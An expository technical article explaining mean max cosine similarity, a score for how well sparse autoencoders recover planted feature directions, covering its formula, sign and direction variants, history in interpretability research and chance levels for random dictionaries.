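# Mean max cosine similarity as a score for recovering planted features

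## What does mean max cosine similarity measure?

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is a score for how closely a set of learned directions matches a set of known ones. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use it to test methods that split a network's internal activity into simpler parts. They make artificial data from directions they have chosen, run the method on that data, and compare the directions it learns with the originals. An MMCS of 1 means the method recovered every original direction exactly, and lower values mean looser matches.

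### Features and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a neural network represents its input as a list of d numbers, the activation vector, which one can picture as an arrow in d-dimensional space. Much of interpretability rests on the hypothesis that this vector is a sum of a few features. A feature here is a fixed direction in the space that stands for some property of the input, say that the text is in French. Each feature enters the sum with a coefficient that grows with how strongly the property is present:

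x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

For any one input, most of the coefficients are zero, which this literature calls "sparse". In the usual version of the hypothesis, the rest are positive.

The number of features n can exceed the number of dimensions d. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial sparse inputs and found that the networks could represent more features than they had dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, for instance five features in two dimensions. They call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, those that overlap with it also look slightly active. This rarely does much harm when features are sparse, because two overlapping features are seldom active at once.

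Superposition makes the directions hard to find. With more directions than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to write the same x as a weighted sum, and it takes the demand for sparsity to narrow them down. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes that demand by learning to rebuild activation vectors from few parts. It has one layer of M hidden units, which researchers call latents. An encoder computes an activation zⱼ for each latent and replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then adds up the reconstruction

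x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ + b

where aⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j and b is a constant offset. The M decoder directions together form the dictionary, and M is its width. Training adjusts encoder and decoder to shrink the squared error between x and x̂ while holding most activations at zero. Some SAEs do this with a penalty on the sum of the activations; TopK SAEs keep only the k largest for each input. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, put the goal as follows: for any feature of the network, the dictionary should contain a direction approximately equal to it.

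Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, so nobody can check whether an SAE has met that goal. Researchers instead use indirect signs such as reconstruction error, but these can mislead. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) points out that an SAE that merely learned to copy its input would have no reconstruction error and would reveal nothing about features.

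Planted features get around the problem because the experimenter knows the direction of every feature, however complicated the data. The experimenter draws n directions, usually at random, and makes each data point by choosing a few of them, giving each a random positive coefficient and adding them up. The SAE receives only the sums. Marks and colleagues made 100 million such points from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with 36 features active at a time, and then compared the SAE's decoder with the original directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more elaborate data, in which some features fire together more often than chance and others form trees, where a child feature can fire only if its parent does.

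Comparing decoder directions with the planted features can contradict what reconstruction error suggests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per point, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents each. When all features were equally likely to be active, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which would seem reasonable on a language model, but found almost none of the features. In one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a decoder direction within about 37 degrees. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

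### The computation

Closeness between directions is a matter of angle, and the cosine of the angle is the usual measure. For two vectors u and v it is their dot product divided by their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and 0.99 to about 8. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths. This is appropriate because an SAE could double the length of a decoder direction, halve its activations and produce exactly the same output, so the length of aⱼ alone gives no information about the feature.

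For planted features fᵢ and decoder directions aⱼ, the score is

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, aⱼ)

Computing mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) starts with scaling every vector to length 1, so that each cosine is a dot product. The dot products of every planted feature with every decoder direction form a table of n rows and M columns. The largest entry in row i is the best-match cosine of planted feature i, and the MMCS is the mean of these n values. A single matrix multiplication produces the whole table, so the calculation takes little compute even at scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plant 16,384 features and recommend SAEs of width 4,096, which makes about 67 million cosines.

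*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, a write-up of experiments on toy data, explains that an MMCS of 0.65 means that a planted feature has, on average, a cosine of 0.65 with the most similar learned direction. Other work reports these best-match cosines without taking their mean. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), for example, gives their median over 256 planted features and counts how many reach 0.90.

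The score uses a maximum because latent 1 need not correspond to planted feature 1. The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, since swapping any two of them, along with their encoder weights, leaves the output unchanged. Two training runs that found identical directions would almost certainly list them in different orders. The number of latents may also differ from the number of planted features. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs exactly as many latents as planted features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately use a quarter as many, arguing that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the unknown number of true features. Taking the maximum over the whole row solves both problems, because reordering the columns does not change the maximum and the row can have any length.

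The formula also fairly closely follows the goal of Cunningham and colleagues, "For any feature there is a direction close to it". The maximum corresponds to "there is" because it picks the closest latent for each planted feature, and the mean relaxes "for any" to "on average". (The strict version would take the lowest best-match cosine instead of the mean.) One latent can be the best match for several planted features. Scores that allow each latent at most one partner, such as the matched mean cosine, need an extra pairing step.

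### An example in the plane

Suppose an experimenter plants three features in two dimensions, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), and an SAE of width 3 learns the directions a₁ = (0.8, 0.6), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, −0.8). All six vectors have length 1, so the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Best-match cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
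| f₂ | 0.60 | 1 | −0.80 | 1 |
| f₃ | −0.96 | −0.80 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The MMCS is (0.80 + 1 + 0.28) / 3, or 0.69. One of the SAE's directions matches f₂ exactly, and the nearest one to f₁ is 37 degrees away. None points towards f₃, since the nearest, a₃, is 74 degrees away.

In this table the best matches happen to lie on the diagonal, so comparing f₁ with a₁, f₂ with a₂ and f₃ with a₃ would also have given 0.69. If the same SAE had listed a₂ before a₁, comparing by position would have given 0.29, but the MMCS would still have been 0.69.

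### Signed or absolute cosine

The −0.96 in the bottom row is a close match with the wrong sign. f₃ lies 16 degrees from the line through a₁ but points the opposite way from a₁. The choice between the signed cosine and its absolute value determines whether this counts as recovery, and papers often don't state which they use. With absolute values, the best match for f₃ rises from 0.28 to 0.96, and the MMCS of the example rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

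The absolute version comes from dictionary learning, an older mathematical field that studies how to recover a set of directions from sparse sums of them. If the coefficients can take either sign, flipping the signs of a direction and its coefficients together leaves the data unchanged, so no method could distinguish the two. *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (2022) therefore treats a dictionary as recoverable only up to sign and order. *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* (2017) counts a planted direction as recovered if some learned direction has an absolute inner product of at least 0.99 with it. Several SAE papers still use the absolute value, including Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, whereas Korznikov and colleagues use the signed cosine.

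Unlike in that older setting, SAE activations are never negative, so a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but cannot subtract it. In the example, all three learned directions have a first coordinate of zero or more. Leaving the constant offset aside, the SAE therefore cannot reconstruct f₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), whose first coordinate is negative. Taking the absolute value hides this failure by raising the maximum similarity for f₃ from 0.28 to 0.96.

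The two versions should agree for features that an SAE has properly recovered, because a latent helps reconstruct the data only if it points in the right direction. They differ where the matches are poor and where two true features point in nearly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues found such opposites in their toy networks, which arranged features in antipodal pairs, where each direction is the negative of the other.

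*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined how an SAE handles pairs of opposite features. The true directions came from the weights of a small network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. A TopK SAE with 128 latents, 4 active at a time, recovered all 22, with an absolute cosine of 0.90 as the threshold for recovery. But the latent that matched feature 8, with an absolute cosine of 0.9997, pointed in the opposite direction. It fired every time feature 1, the opposite of feature 8, was present, and never fired in 500 samples of feature 8. A second pair behaved the same way, so 2 of the 22 recovered features had no latent that responded to them. Better training would not fix this, because a more accurate SAE only brings the absolute cosine closer to 1.

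The reversed match could still be used to steer the network. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, the network's output for feature 8 rose about 310 times as much as its other outputs moved on average. So the absolute cosine is a fair measure for steering, where the sign can be chosen by hand. The signed cosine is the better default for judging which features an SAE can detect or reconstruct.

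### Which set the average runs over

MMCS takes the maximum along each row of the table and averages over planted features. One can equally take the maximum down each column and average over learned directions, which gives the reverse MMCS:

reverse MMCS = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(fᵢ, aⱼ)

In the example, the column maxima are 0.80, 1 and 0.60, so the reverse MMCS is 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the MMCS. The scores differ because no learned direction has f₃ as its closest planted feature. The SAE's worst failure, its poor recovery of f₃, is therefore missing from the reverse average but is one of the three terms in the forward average. The forward score measures how well the dictionary covers the planted features, while the reverse score measures how well those features account for the dictionary.

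Papers differ on which of the two versions they call MMCS. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) credits the definition to Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who introduced the score in 2022, and describes it as a comparison between a learned dictionary and a ground-truth one. Its formula averages over the learned dictionary, which makes it the reverse version. Korznikov and colleagues cite the same origin but search for the nearest latent to each true feature, which is the forward version. Readers comparing scores from two papers therefore need to check the formula in each.

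The name is also used when there are no planted features. Marks and colleagues apply the formula to two SAEs trained on the same data, with the second dictionary in place of the ground truth, and reward the pair for agreeing. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses it to compare an SAE trained on one layer of a language model with an SAE trained on several. The paper warns that the direction of the maximum matters for interpretation and specifies that it averages over the features of the single-layer SAE. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) defines its measure more explicitly than most papers do. It compares SAEs from different random starting points by absolute cosine and averages in both directions.

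Agreement between two SAEs is at best a rough guide to feature recovery. On planted data, Marks and colleagues found a correlation of 0.625 between a latent's similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE and its similarity to a planted feature. A small cluster of latents, about 15 per SAE in some runs, weakened the correlation because they appeared in both SAEs but did not resemble any planted feature.

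Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a similar name, "mean max absolute cosine similarity", for a different quantity. They take each planted feature's absolute cosine similarity to its closest neighbour among the other planted features, then average the results. This measures superposition, is about 0.15 in their benchmark, and is fixed before any SAE is trained.

### Directions and firing

MMCS depends only on the SAE's decoder directions, not on the encoder, which determines when each latent fires and how strongly. If we lowered the encoder biases of an SAE with a perfect MMCS of 1 until no latent ever fired, the SAE would return the same constant for every input, but its MMCS would still be 1.

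Trained SAEs show milder versions of this, and not only with antipodal pairs. Bal also examined a poorer SAE that kept 13 latents active per input. For 17 of the 22 features, the closest latent never fired when the feature appeared by itself, though one of these latents had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature. Bal attributes this to competition between latents. A TopK SAE keeps only the highest activations for each input, and a latent whose decoder direction fits well may never be among them. Using the same weights for encoder and decoder, as Cunningham and colleagues and Marks and colleagues do, makes each latent respond to the same direction it writes, but a bias or competition for the top k places can still keep it silent.

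Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore score firing separately. They treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector for its closest planted feature and use the known coefficients to count its false alarms and misses.

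## How did it become the standard toy-model score?

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, introduced mean max cosine similarity to SAE research in December 2022. In their interim report, they tested whether an SAE could recover features from superposition, first on toy data and then on a small language model. Within a year, other researchers had repeated the toy experiments, published code for them and applied the score to language models.

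### The 2022 experiments

Robert Huben explained the experiments in *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (June 2023). The toy data came from 512 planted features, drawn uniformly from the unit vectors in 256 dimensions. Each of roughly 15 million data points combined about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and certain pairs appeared together more or less often than they would by chance.

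Anyone who trains an SAE of this kind must first choose its width and the coefficient of its sparsity penalty, which determines how much reconstruction accuracy the training gives up to keep activations low. Sharkey and colleagues trained many SAEs over a grid of these two settings and plotted each one's MMCS as a colour in a heat map. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge recap in their 2023 slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, that yellow means the SAE recovered the planted features and pink or purple means it did not.

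Recovery was good for penalty coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. The SAE needed at least as many latents as planted features, and the MMCS stayed high up to about eight times that number. Researchers running a sweep like this mainly need to tell good settings from bad ones, and one number per SAE is convenient for that.

A group at Anthropic was doing similar work at the time. Tristan Hume, one of its members, commented on the report and liked that the score had "an understandable 0-1 scale". Anthropic had been using the length of the difference between the true vector and the learned one. For vectors of length 1 the two measures carry the same information, because

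‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

but a cosine of 0.90 is easier to read than the equivalent distance of 0.45. Anthropic's measure did have the advantage that it also worked for vectors of other lengths.

### Replications on toy data

Conjecture's code was proprietary. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs repeated the toy experiments and put their own code on GitHub so that others could test and extend it. Their post, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, shows three of the original plots next to new versions. The plots show a heat map of MMCS with the true features, the number of dead latents (those that never fire) capped at 100, and a comparison of each dictionary with larger ones trained under the same penalty.

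The post also credits Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai with replications. Sharkey, from the original team, answered Cunningham and Riggs's questions, and Pierre Peigné, whom Sharkey supervised, contributed some of the code that generated the data. This makes their replication a weaker independent check, but it probably helped keep the toy data and the score the same across groups.

Peigné used the score to measure training speed in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, a study from the SERI MATS research training programme. He tested whether a better starting dictionary would shorten training. He planted 256, 512 or 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, gave each SAE one latent per feature, and recorded how long the MMCS took to reach 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. Training stopped at 0.99 or after a fixed number of steps.

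The original experiments used orthogonal initialisation, which starts with directions as close to perpendicular as possible. Peigné compared this with copying a random sample of data points into the dictionary. The sampled data gave the SAE a head start, and with 256 and 1,024 features it also reached a score of 0.95 sooner on average. But from 0.95 onwards, orthogonal initialisation was always faster.

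Which method was fastest therefore depended on the MMCS threshold. Peigné's explanation is that the final increase in MMCS depends on rare features, which a random sample of the data mostly misses. This is plausible, because if a missing feature still has a best-match cosine of 0.3 and every other feature has a cosine of 1, an MMCS of 0.95 allows about 7% of the features to be missing, but 0.99 allows only 1.4%. When Peigné put likely rare features into the starting dictionary, some versions reached 0.99 about 10% faster than orthogonal initialisation, though he warns that these results are "a bit weird and not very conclusive".

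### A larger dictionary in place of the truth

A language model has no planted features to compare with, so Sharkey and colleagues compared each learned dictionary with a larger one. Huben's explainer gives the reasoning. A dictionary of the right width should contain the true features, and a wider one should contain them too, along with surplus directions such as dead latents or duplicate features. The true features should therefore appear in both dictionaries, but there is no reason to expect a dead latent's direction to recur. The score takes each direction in the smaller dictionary, finds its highest cosine similarity with any direction in the larger one, and averages these maxima. A high mean suggests that the smaller dictionary consists of true features. Because the average runs over the dictionary under test, the calculation has the form of a reverse MMCS. This may be why *Residual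 Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* defines the score in that direction, since it mentions larger dictionaries as a common substitute for the missing ground truth.

Huben doubted that the comparison could identify the right width. In the original toy results, the dictionary that seemed to agree most with larger ones had only half as many latents as there were planted features. Huben guessed that a small dictionary learns the most common features first, so everything in it would recur in a larger dictionary even though half the features were missing. If that is right, high agreement is evidence that the learned directions are real, but not that the dictionary includes every feature. In May 2023, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research notes, mentioned the report's ways of choosing a width but added that "the answer seems non-obvious".

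The comparison did not work at first on the language model, which had 31 million parameters. The SAEs were trained on its 256-dimensional activations, and Sharkey and colleagues later suspected that they had badly undertrained them. In January and February 2023 they tried again with a much smaller transformer, whose internal state had 16 dimensions, and trained SAEs on 64-dimensional activations from its third layer. They also made the toy data harder by planting eight features per dimension instead of two. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, posted in April 2023, reports that the plots for the two kinds of data now looked much more alike. It estimates, "very, very tentatively", that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. Since both the model and the toy data had changed, the closer resemblance does not show that the method would work on the original model.

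About two weeks after their toy replication, Cunningham and Riggs repeated this work as well, on a six-layer transformer with a 32-dimensional internal state. Small dictionaries agreed closely with larger ones, but agreement fell as the dictionaries got wider. The individual cosines fell into two groups, one near 1 and the other between about 0.25 and 0.4, roughly where random directions would fall. As the dictionary grew, more directions recurred, but the number that matched nothing grew faster and pulled the mean down. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* suggests that the recurring directions might be the "real" features and the others dead neurons or noise, but marks both ideas as speculation.

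Repeating the sweep also explained the diagonal stripes in the original heat maps. The training code divided the sparsity penalty by the width of the dictionary, so doubling both the width and the coefficient left the effective penalty unchanged. Once Cunningham and Riggs removed the division, the same coefficient worked across a wide range of widths.

These replications grew into the September 2023 paper by Cunningham, Riggs, Huben, Sharkey and colleagues. It cites the 2022 toy experiments as evidence that a sparsity penalty can recover the features that generated the data. For its own dictionaries, which were trained on language models, it instead had a language model describe each latent and measured how well the description predicted the latent's activity. High MMCS on toy data had thus become part of the case for applying SAEs to real models, even though MMCS could not be used on those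 models.

Researchers still compare dictionaries of different widths. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares two SAEs, one twice as wide as the other. In the first layer, the smaller dictionary's directions had a mean best-match cosine of 0.940 with the larger one, and more than 80% had a best match above 0.9. In deeper layers, the mean and the share above 0.9 no longer rose and fell together, so the paper reports both.

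The name is now also used for a measure of similarity within a single dictionary, where higher is not better. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* takes each latent's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour among the other latents, and uses the mean as a rough sign of feature splitting, in which a wider SAE divides one feature among several similar latents. The mean fell from 0.275 for Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, to 0.180 for the 1.4-billion-parameter version. A reader who mistook these numbers for recovery scores would think that the SAEs had failed.

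### Older recovery counts and the appeal of a mean

Dictionary learning had its own way of scoring recovery long before SAEs. The designers of K-SVD, an algorithm published in 2006, tested it by planting 50 random directions in 20 dimensions and generating 1,500 signals, each a mixture of three. For every planted direction they found the closest learned one, and they counted a success if the distance between the two was below 0.01. *Sparse representation of signals with the K-SVD algorithm*, a later write-up of the method, generalises the count to any tolerance ε. In the notation used here, with a*ᵢ for the learned direction closest to fᵢ and all vectors of length 1, it is

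P(ε) = number of planted features i for which 1 − |fᵢ · a*ᵢ| < ε

At ε = 0.01, a feature counts as found if its absolute cosine with the closest learned direction is above 0.99. MMCS also finds the closest direction for each feature, but it then averages the cosines instead of counting how many pass a threshold. The signed version of MMCS leaves out the absolute value.

Averaging avoids the need for a threshold, which is hard to choose on principle. Recent SAE papers use different values. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* requires a cosine of 0.95 for recovery, Bal requires 0.90, and Korznikov and colleagues, in their sanity checks, use 0.80 for one of their counts. If every best-match cosine were 0.92, an SAE would have recovered all the features at Bal's threshold and none at 0.95, but its MMCS would be 0.92 in either case. A mean also rises gradually during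 training, while a count can stay at zero until the first feature reaches the threshold.

MMCS also needs no matching algorithm. To pair each latent with at most one feature, researchers usually use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of latents, which hardly matters for toy models with a few hundred features but does for large dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, calculated the mean with and without matching for pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting point, most of them with 32,768 latents. The two means followed very similar trends, and the one without matching was slightly higher because some latents shared a best match. Skipping the matching therefore made little difference to the score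 in that setting. Both SAEs in a pair had the same width and training recipe, though, so the result may not carry over to a comparison between planted features and a dictionary of a different size.

The score can be computed for a dictionary of any width, which was useful from the start because the 2022 sweep included dictionaries both smaller and much larger than the set of planted features. One-to-one matching would have left some features or latents unmatched and required a rule for scoring them.

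Few people recorded why they adopted the score. Hume praised its scale. Huben pointed out that it ignores the order and length of the learned vectors, which is also true of the K-SVD count. Peigné simply wrote that he had used "the same metric as in the original work". Much of the early work came from people who knew Sharkey or shared code with one another, and wanting results comparable with the first heat maps was probably enough reason to use the score.

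### Practice in 2026

In July 2026, Bal called the absolute cosine between a target direction and its best-matching decoder direction "the field's dominant recovery metric". That seems right for the best-match cosine. The mean of these cosines was the usual summary in toy-model work in 2023, but by 2026 it was one of several summaries in use.

The clearest recent use of the mean is outside toy data. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons to fire at once in each MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position in the text separately. Each layer's output is exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. These vectors can stand in for planted features, even though the model learned them in training.

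The paper credits the 2022 report for the score and averages over the true vectors, as in the forward version. An SAE trained to rebuild the middle layer's outputs had an MMCS of 0.465. A transcoder, which has a similar structure but predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The transcoder also scored higher at two other sparsity levels and with two variants of the training method. MMCS suits this comparison because both dictionaries had the same width and were compared with the same 8,192 vectors.

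Other 2026 papers with known true directions summarise the match differently. Bal, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, and the sanity checks by Korznikov and colleagues all report how many features were recovered. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the matched mean cosine, which has a precedent in *Position* (2025). That paper, which urges researchers to judge SAEs by their consistency across training runs, used one-to-one matching to score recovery of 16 planted features in 8 dimensions.

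Comparisons between training runs still use the mean, usually alongside another measure or a baseline. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports it with the share of latents whose best match exceeds 0.7. It also reports a stricter count, which includes two latents only if one-to-one matching pairs them by both their encoders and their decoders. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compares the MMCS between runs with the value for random dictionaries. For SAEs trained on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, the score levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value.

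## What would untrained directions score?

A dictionary of random directions scores above 0 because MMCS keeps the largest of M cosines for each planted feature, and the largest of many random numbers usually lies well above their mean. Before any training, 1,024 random directions in 128 dimensions have an MMCS of about 0.28, and 128 random directions in 8 dimensions have one of about 0.79. This chance level depends strongly on the dimension d and weakly on the width M, so both are needed to interpret a raw score.

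### The cosine of two random directions

"Random" here means every direction is equally likely. Scaling a vector of d independent standard normal numbers to length 1 gives a random direction. If we rotate the space so that a planted feature lies along the first axis, all angles stay the same, and the cosine between the random vector and the feature equals the vector's first coordinate.

That coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates sum to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same mean, so each has mean 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.35 in 8 dimensions, 0.088 in 128 and 0.036 in 768.

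The full distribution takes one more step. The points on the unit sphere whose first coordinate equals x form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − x²), which shrinks as x moves away from 0. Working out how much of the surface lies at each x gives the density

f(x) = C (1 − x²)^((d−3)/2)

for x between −1 and 1, where the constant C makes the total probability 1. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, state the same result for the angle θ, whose density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2).

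In three dimensions the exponent is 0, and every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. As d grows, the density concentrates around 0 and approaches a normal curve. Cai and colleagues plotted the density of the rescaled angle and found it very close to normal from five dimensions upwards. In 128 dimensions, 95% of random cosines lie between about −0.17 and 0.17, so a random direction is usually a poor match for any given feature.

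### The best of M cosines

For one planted feature, a random dictionary supplies M independent draws from this density. The largest draw is below x only if all M draws are. If F(x) is the probability that one cosine falls below x, the best-match cosine falls below x with probability F(x)^M. The chance level, S₀, is the mean of that distribution:

S₀ = ∫ x · M f(x) F(x)^(M−1) dx

Robert Huben derived the same distribution in a footnote to *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, with the caveat that the planted features' best matches are not fully independent because all the features share one dictionary. This does not affect S₀, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means even when the terms are dependent. The dependence can only affect how much the score varies from one random dictionary to the next, and that variation is small. With 256 planted features and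 256 latents in 128 dimensions, the standard deviation is roughly 0.002. Scoring a single random dictionary therefore gives S₀ to about two decimal places without evaluating the integral.

A rough formula shows how S₀ depends on d and M. In the normal approximation, the probability that one cosine exceeds t falls off like e^(−dt²/2). The best of M draws should lie near the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/M. Setting e^(−dt²/2) equal to 1/M and solving for t gives

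t ≈ √(2 ln M / d)

Quadrupling the number of dimensions therefore halves the chance level, while doubling the width M from 256 to 512 raises it by only 6%. Because the chance level depends so weakly on M, adding random directions to a dictionary does little to improve the match for features it has missed.

The formula overestimates the mean. For d = 128 and M = 256 it gives 0.29, but the true mean is 0.25. The error arises because e^(−dt²/2) describes how fast the tail of the normal curve falls but omits a factor that makes the tail smaller. A single random cosine exceeds 0.29 with a probability of about 0.0004, while the derivation uses 1/256, or 0.0039. The relative error shrinks very slowly as M grows. For normally distributed numbers, the formula is 18% too high at M = 256 and still 8% too high at a million. In low dimensions it can exceed 1, the maximum possible cosine. For example,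 it gives 1.10 for 128 directions in 8 dimensions.

Using absolute instead of signed cosines raises the chance level slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27 at d = 128 and M = 256. A planted feature can then match either aⱼ or −aⱼ, so the maximum of M absolute cosines behaves almost exactly like the maximum of 2M signed ones.

### A limit for any arrangement

Untrained dictionaries are not always random. Orthogonal initialisation, for instance, spreads its directions out on purpose, and one might expect a well-spread dictionary to come closer to the planted features than a random one. It can do so only slightly. Zhang (2013), in *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection*, took M directions placed anywhere at all and one further direction drawn uniformly at random. As M grows, the probability that their largest absolute cosine exceeds the following value by any fixed percentage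 goes to zero:

√(1 − M^(−2/(d−1)))

This follows from surface area. The directions within an angle θ of aⱼ form a cap on the unit sphere, and for θ below 90 degrees the cap covers at most (sin θ)^(d−1)/2 of the surface. An absolute cosine also counts the opposite cap, so M latents cover at most M (sin θ)^(d−1) of the surface. When that quantity equals 1, cos θ equals Zhang's bound. At smaller angles the caps cannot cover the sphere, so a random planted feature will probably fall outside all of them. In high dimensions a cap is much smaller than this estimate. With d = 128 and M = 256 the bound is 0.29, and no arrangement of latents can give more than about 11% of random planted features a signed cosine above it.

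The same count of caps also bounds the mean. No arrangement of 256 directions in 128 dimensions can average more than about 0.26 over random planted features, and random directions already average 0.25. For 1,024 directions, the bound is 0.29 and random directions average 0.28. Zhang also proved that uniformly random directions attain the bound in the limit, so optimizing the arrangement gains little at large M.

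In high dimensions the bound rises very slowly as M grows. At d = 128 it reaches 0.5 when M is about 86 million and 0.9 when M is about 10⁴⁶. Korznikov and colleagues used a similar cap argument for a dictionary of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of their SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. They put the probability that any of these directions has a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature below 10⁻³¹⁵.

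Zhang's result requires the planted feature to be random with respect to the dictionary, meaning that no information about the features went into choosing the directions. This condition matters a great deal for SAEs. An MMCS well above the bound is good evidence that such information has reached the dictionary, but it doesn't show that training put it there.

### Chance levels for typical set-ups

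The table gives the chance level for several combinations of dimension and width, computed from the exact distribution. It includes the rough formula and Zhang's bound for comparison.

| d | M | Chance level, signed | Chance level, absolute | √(2 ln M / d) | Zhang's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 256 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
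| 128 | 256 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 128 | 512 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 128 | 4,096 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 256 | 512 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 768 | 4,096 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For a dictionary width of 4,096, the chance level falls from 0.31 in 128 dimensions to 0.13 in 768. In 128 dimensions, making the dictionary 32 times as wide raises the chance level only from 0.25 to 0.33. A raw score of 0.35 would therefore be no better than chance in the 100-dimensional experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, but nearly three times the chance level in 768 dimensions.

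Comparisons within one set-up are safer. In the original 2022 toy data, which had 256 dimensions, the chance level rises only from 0.19 with 512 latents to 0.22 with 4,096, so extra latents alone can explain almost none of the contrast in those heat maps.

The very high chance level in the first row matters because small toy models are common. Bal's SAE had 128 latents in 8 dimensions, and Bal scored it by absolute cosine, which gives a chance level of 0.83. A mean of 0.85 in that set-up would have been almost no evidence of recovery. Counts of recovered features also have a chance level. At Bal's threshold of 0.90, a random dictionary of that size would appear to recover about one feature in nine, or two or three of the 22. The SAE recovered all 22, so the result stands. Chance matches are not a problem for counts in 100 dimensions, where the probability that any of 3,200 random directions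 reaches a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻¹⁸. Even a few matches at that level cannot be luck.

### Measured chance levels

Liu derived a null value for random dictionaries in the same way, from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines. The prediction was within 0.03% of the values from simulated dictionaries in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu's scores compare SAEs from different random starting points and involve no planted features, but the null is the same because, when both dictionaries are random, one of them can be treated as the planted features.

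Liu's main result also agrees with the table. Its score of 0.73 is 2.44 times the random value, so the random value is about 0.30. In 128 dimensions, this is the chance level for about 2,000 latents by signed cosine, or about 1,000 by absolute cosine.

Peigné's experiments provide a second check, this time with planted features. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* reports that dictionaries with orthogonal initialisation started with an MMCS below 0.30. They had 256, 512 or 1,024 latents in 128 dimensions, and the table gives 0.25, 0.27 and 0.28 for those sizes. No arrangement of 1,024 directions in 128 dimensions can average more than about 0.29, so the orthogonal starting point could hardly have scored any higher.

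Huben made the most detailed comparison. It tests a remark by Cunningham and Riggs, in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, that the lower of their two groups of cosines looked like those of random directions. Huben took the dictionary with 1,024 latents, trained on 128-dimensional activations, and computed each latent's largest cosine with any direction in the dictionary of 8,192. The histogram's lower peak was near 0.3.

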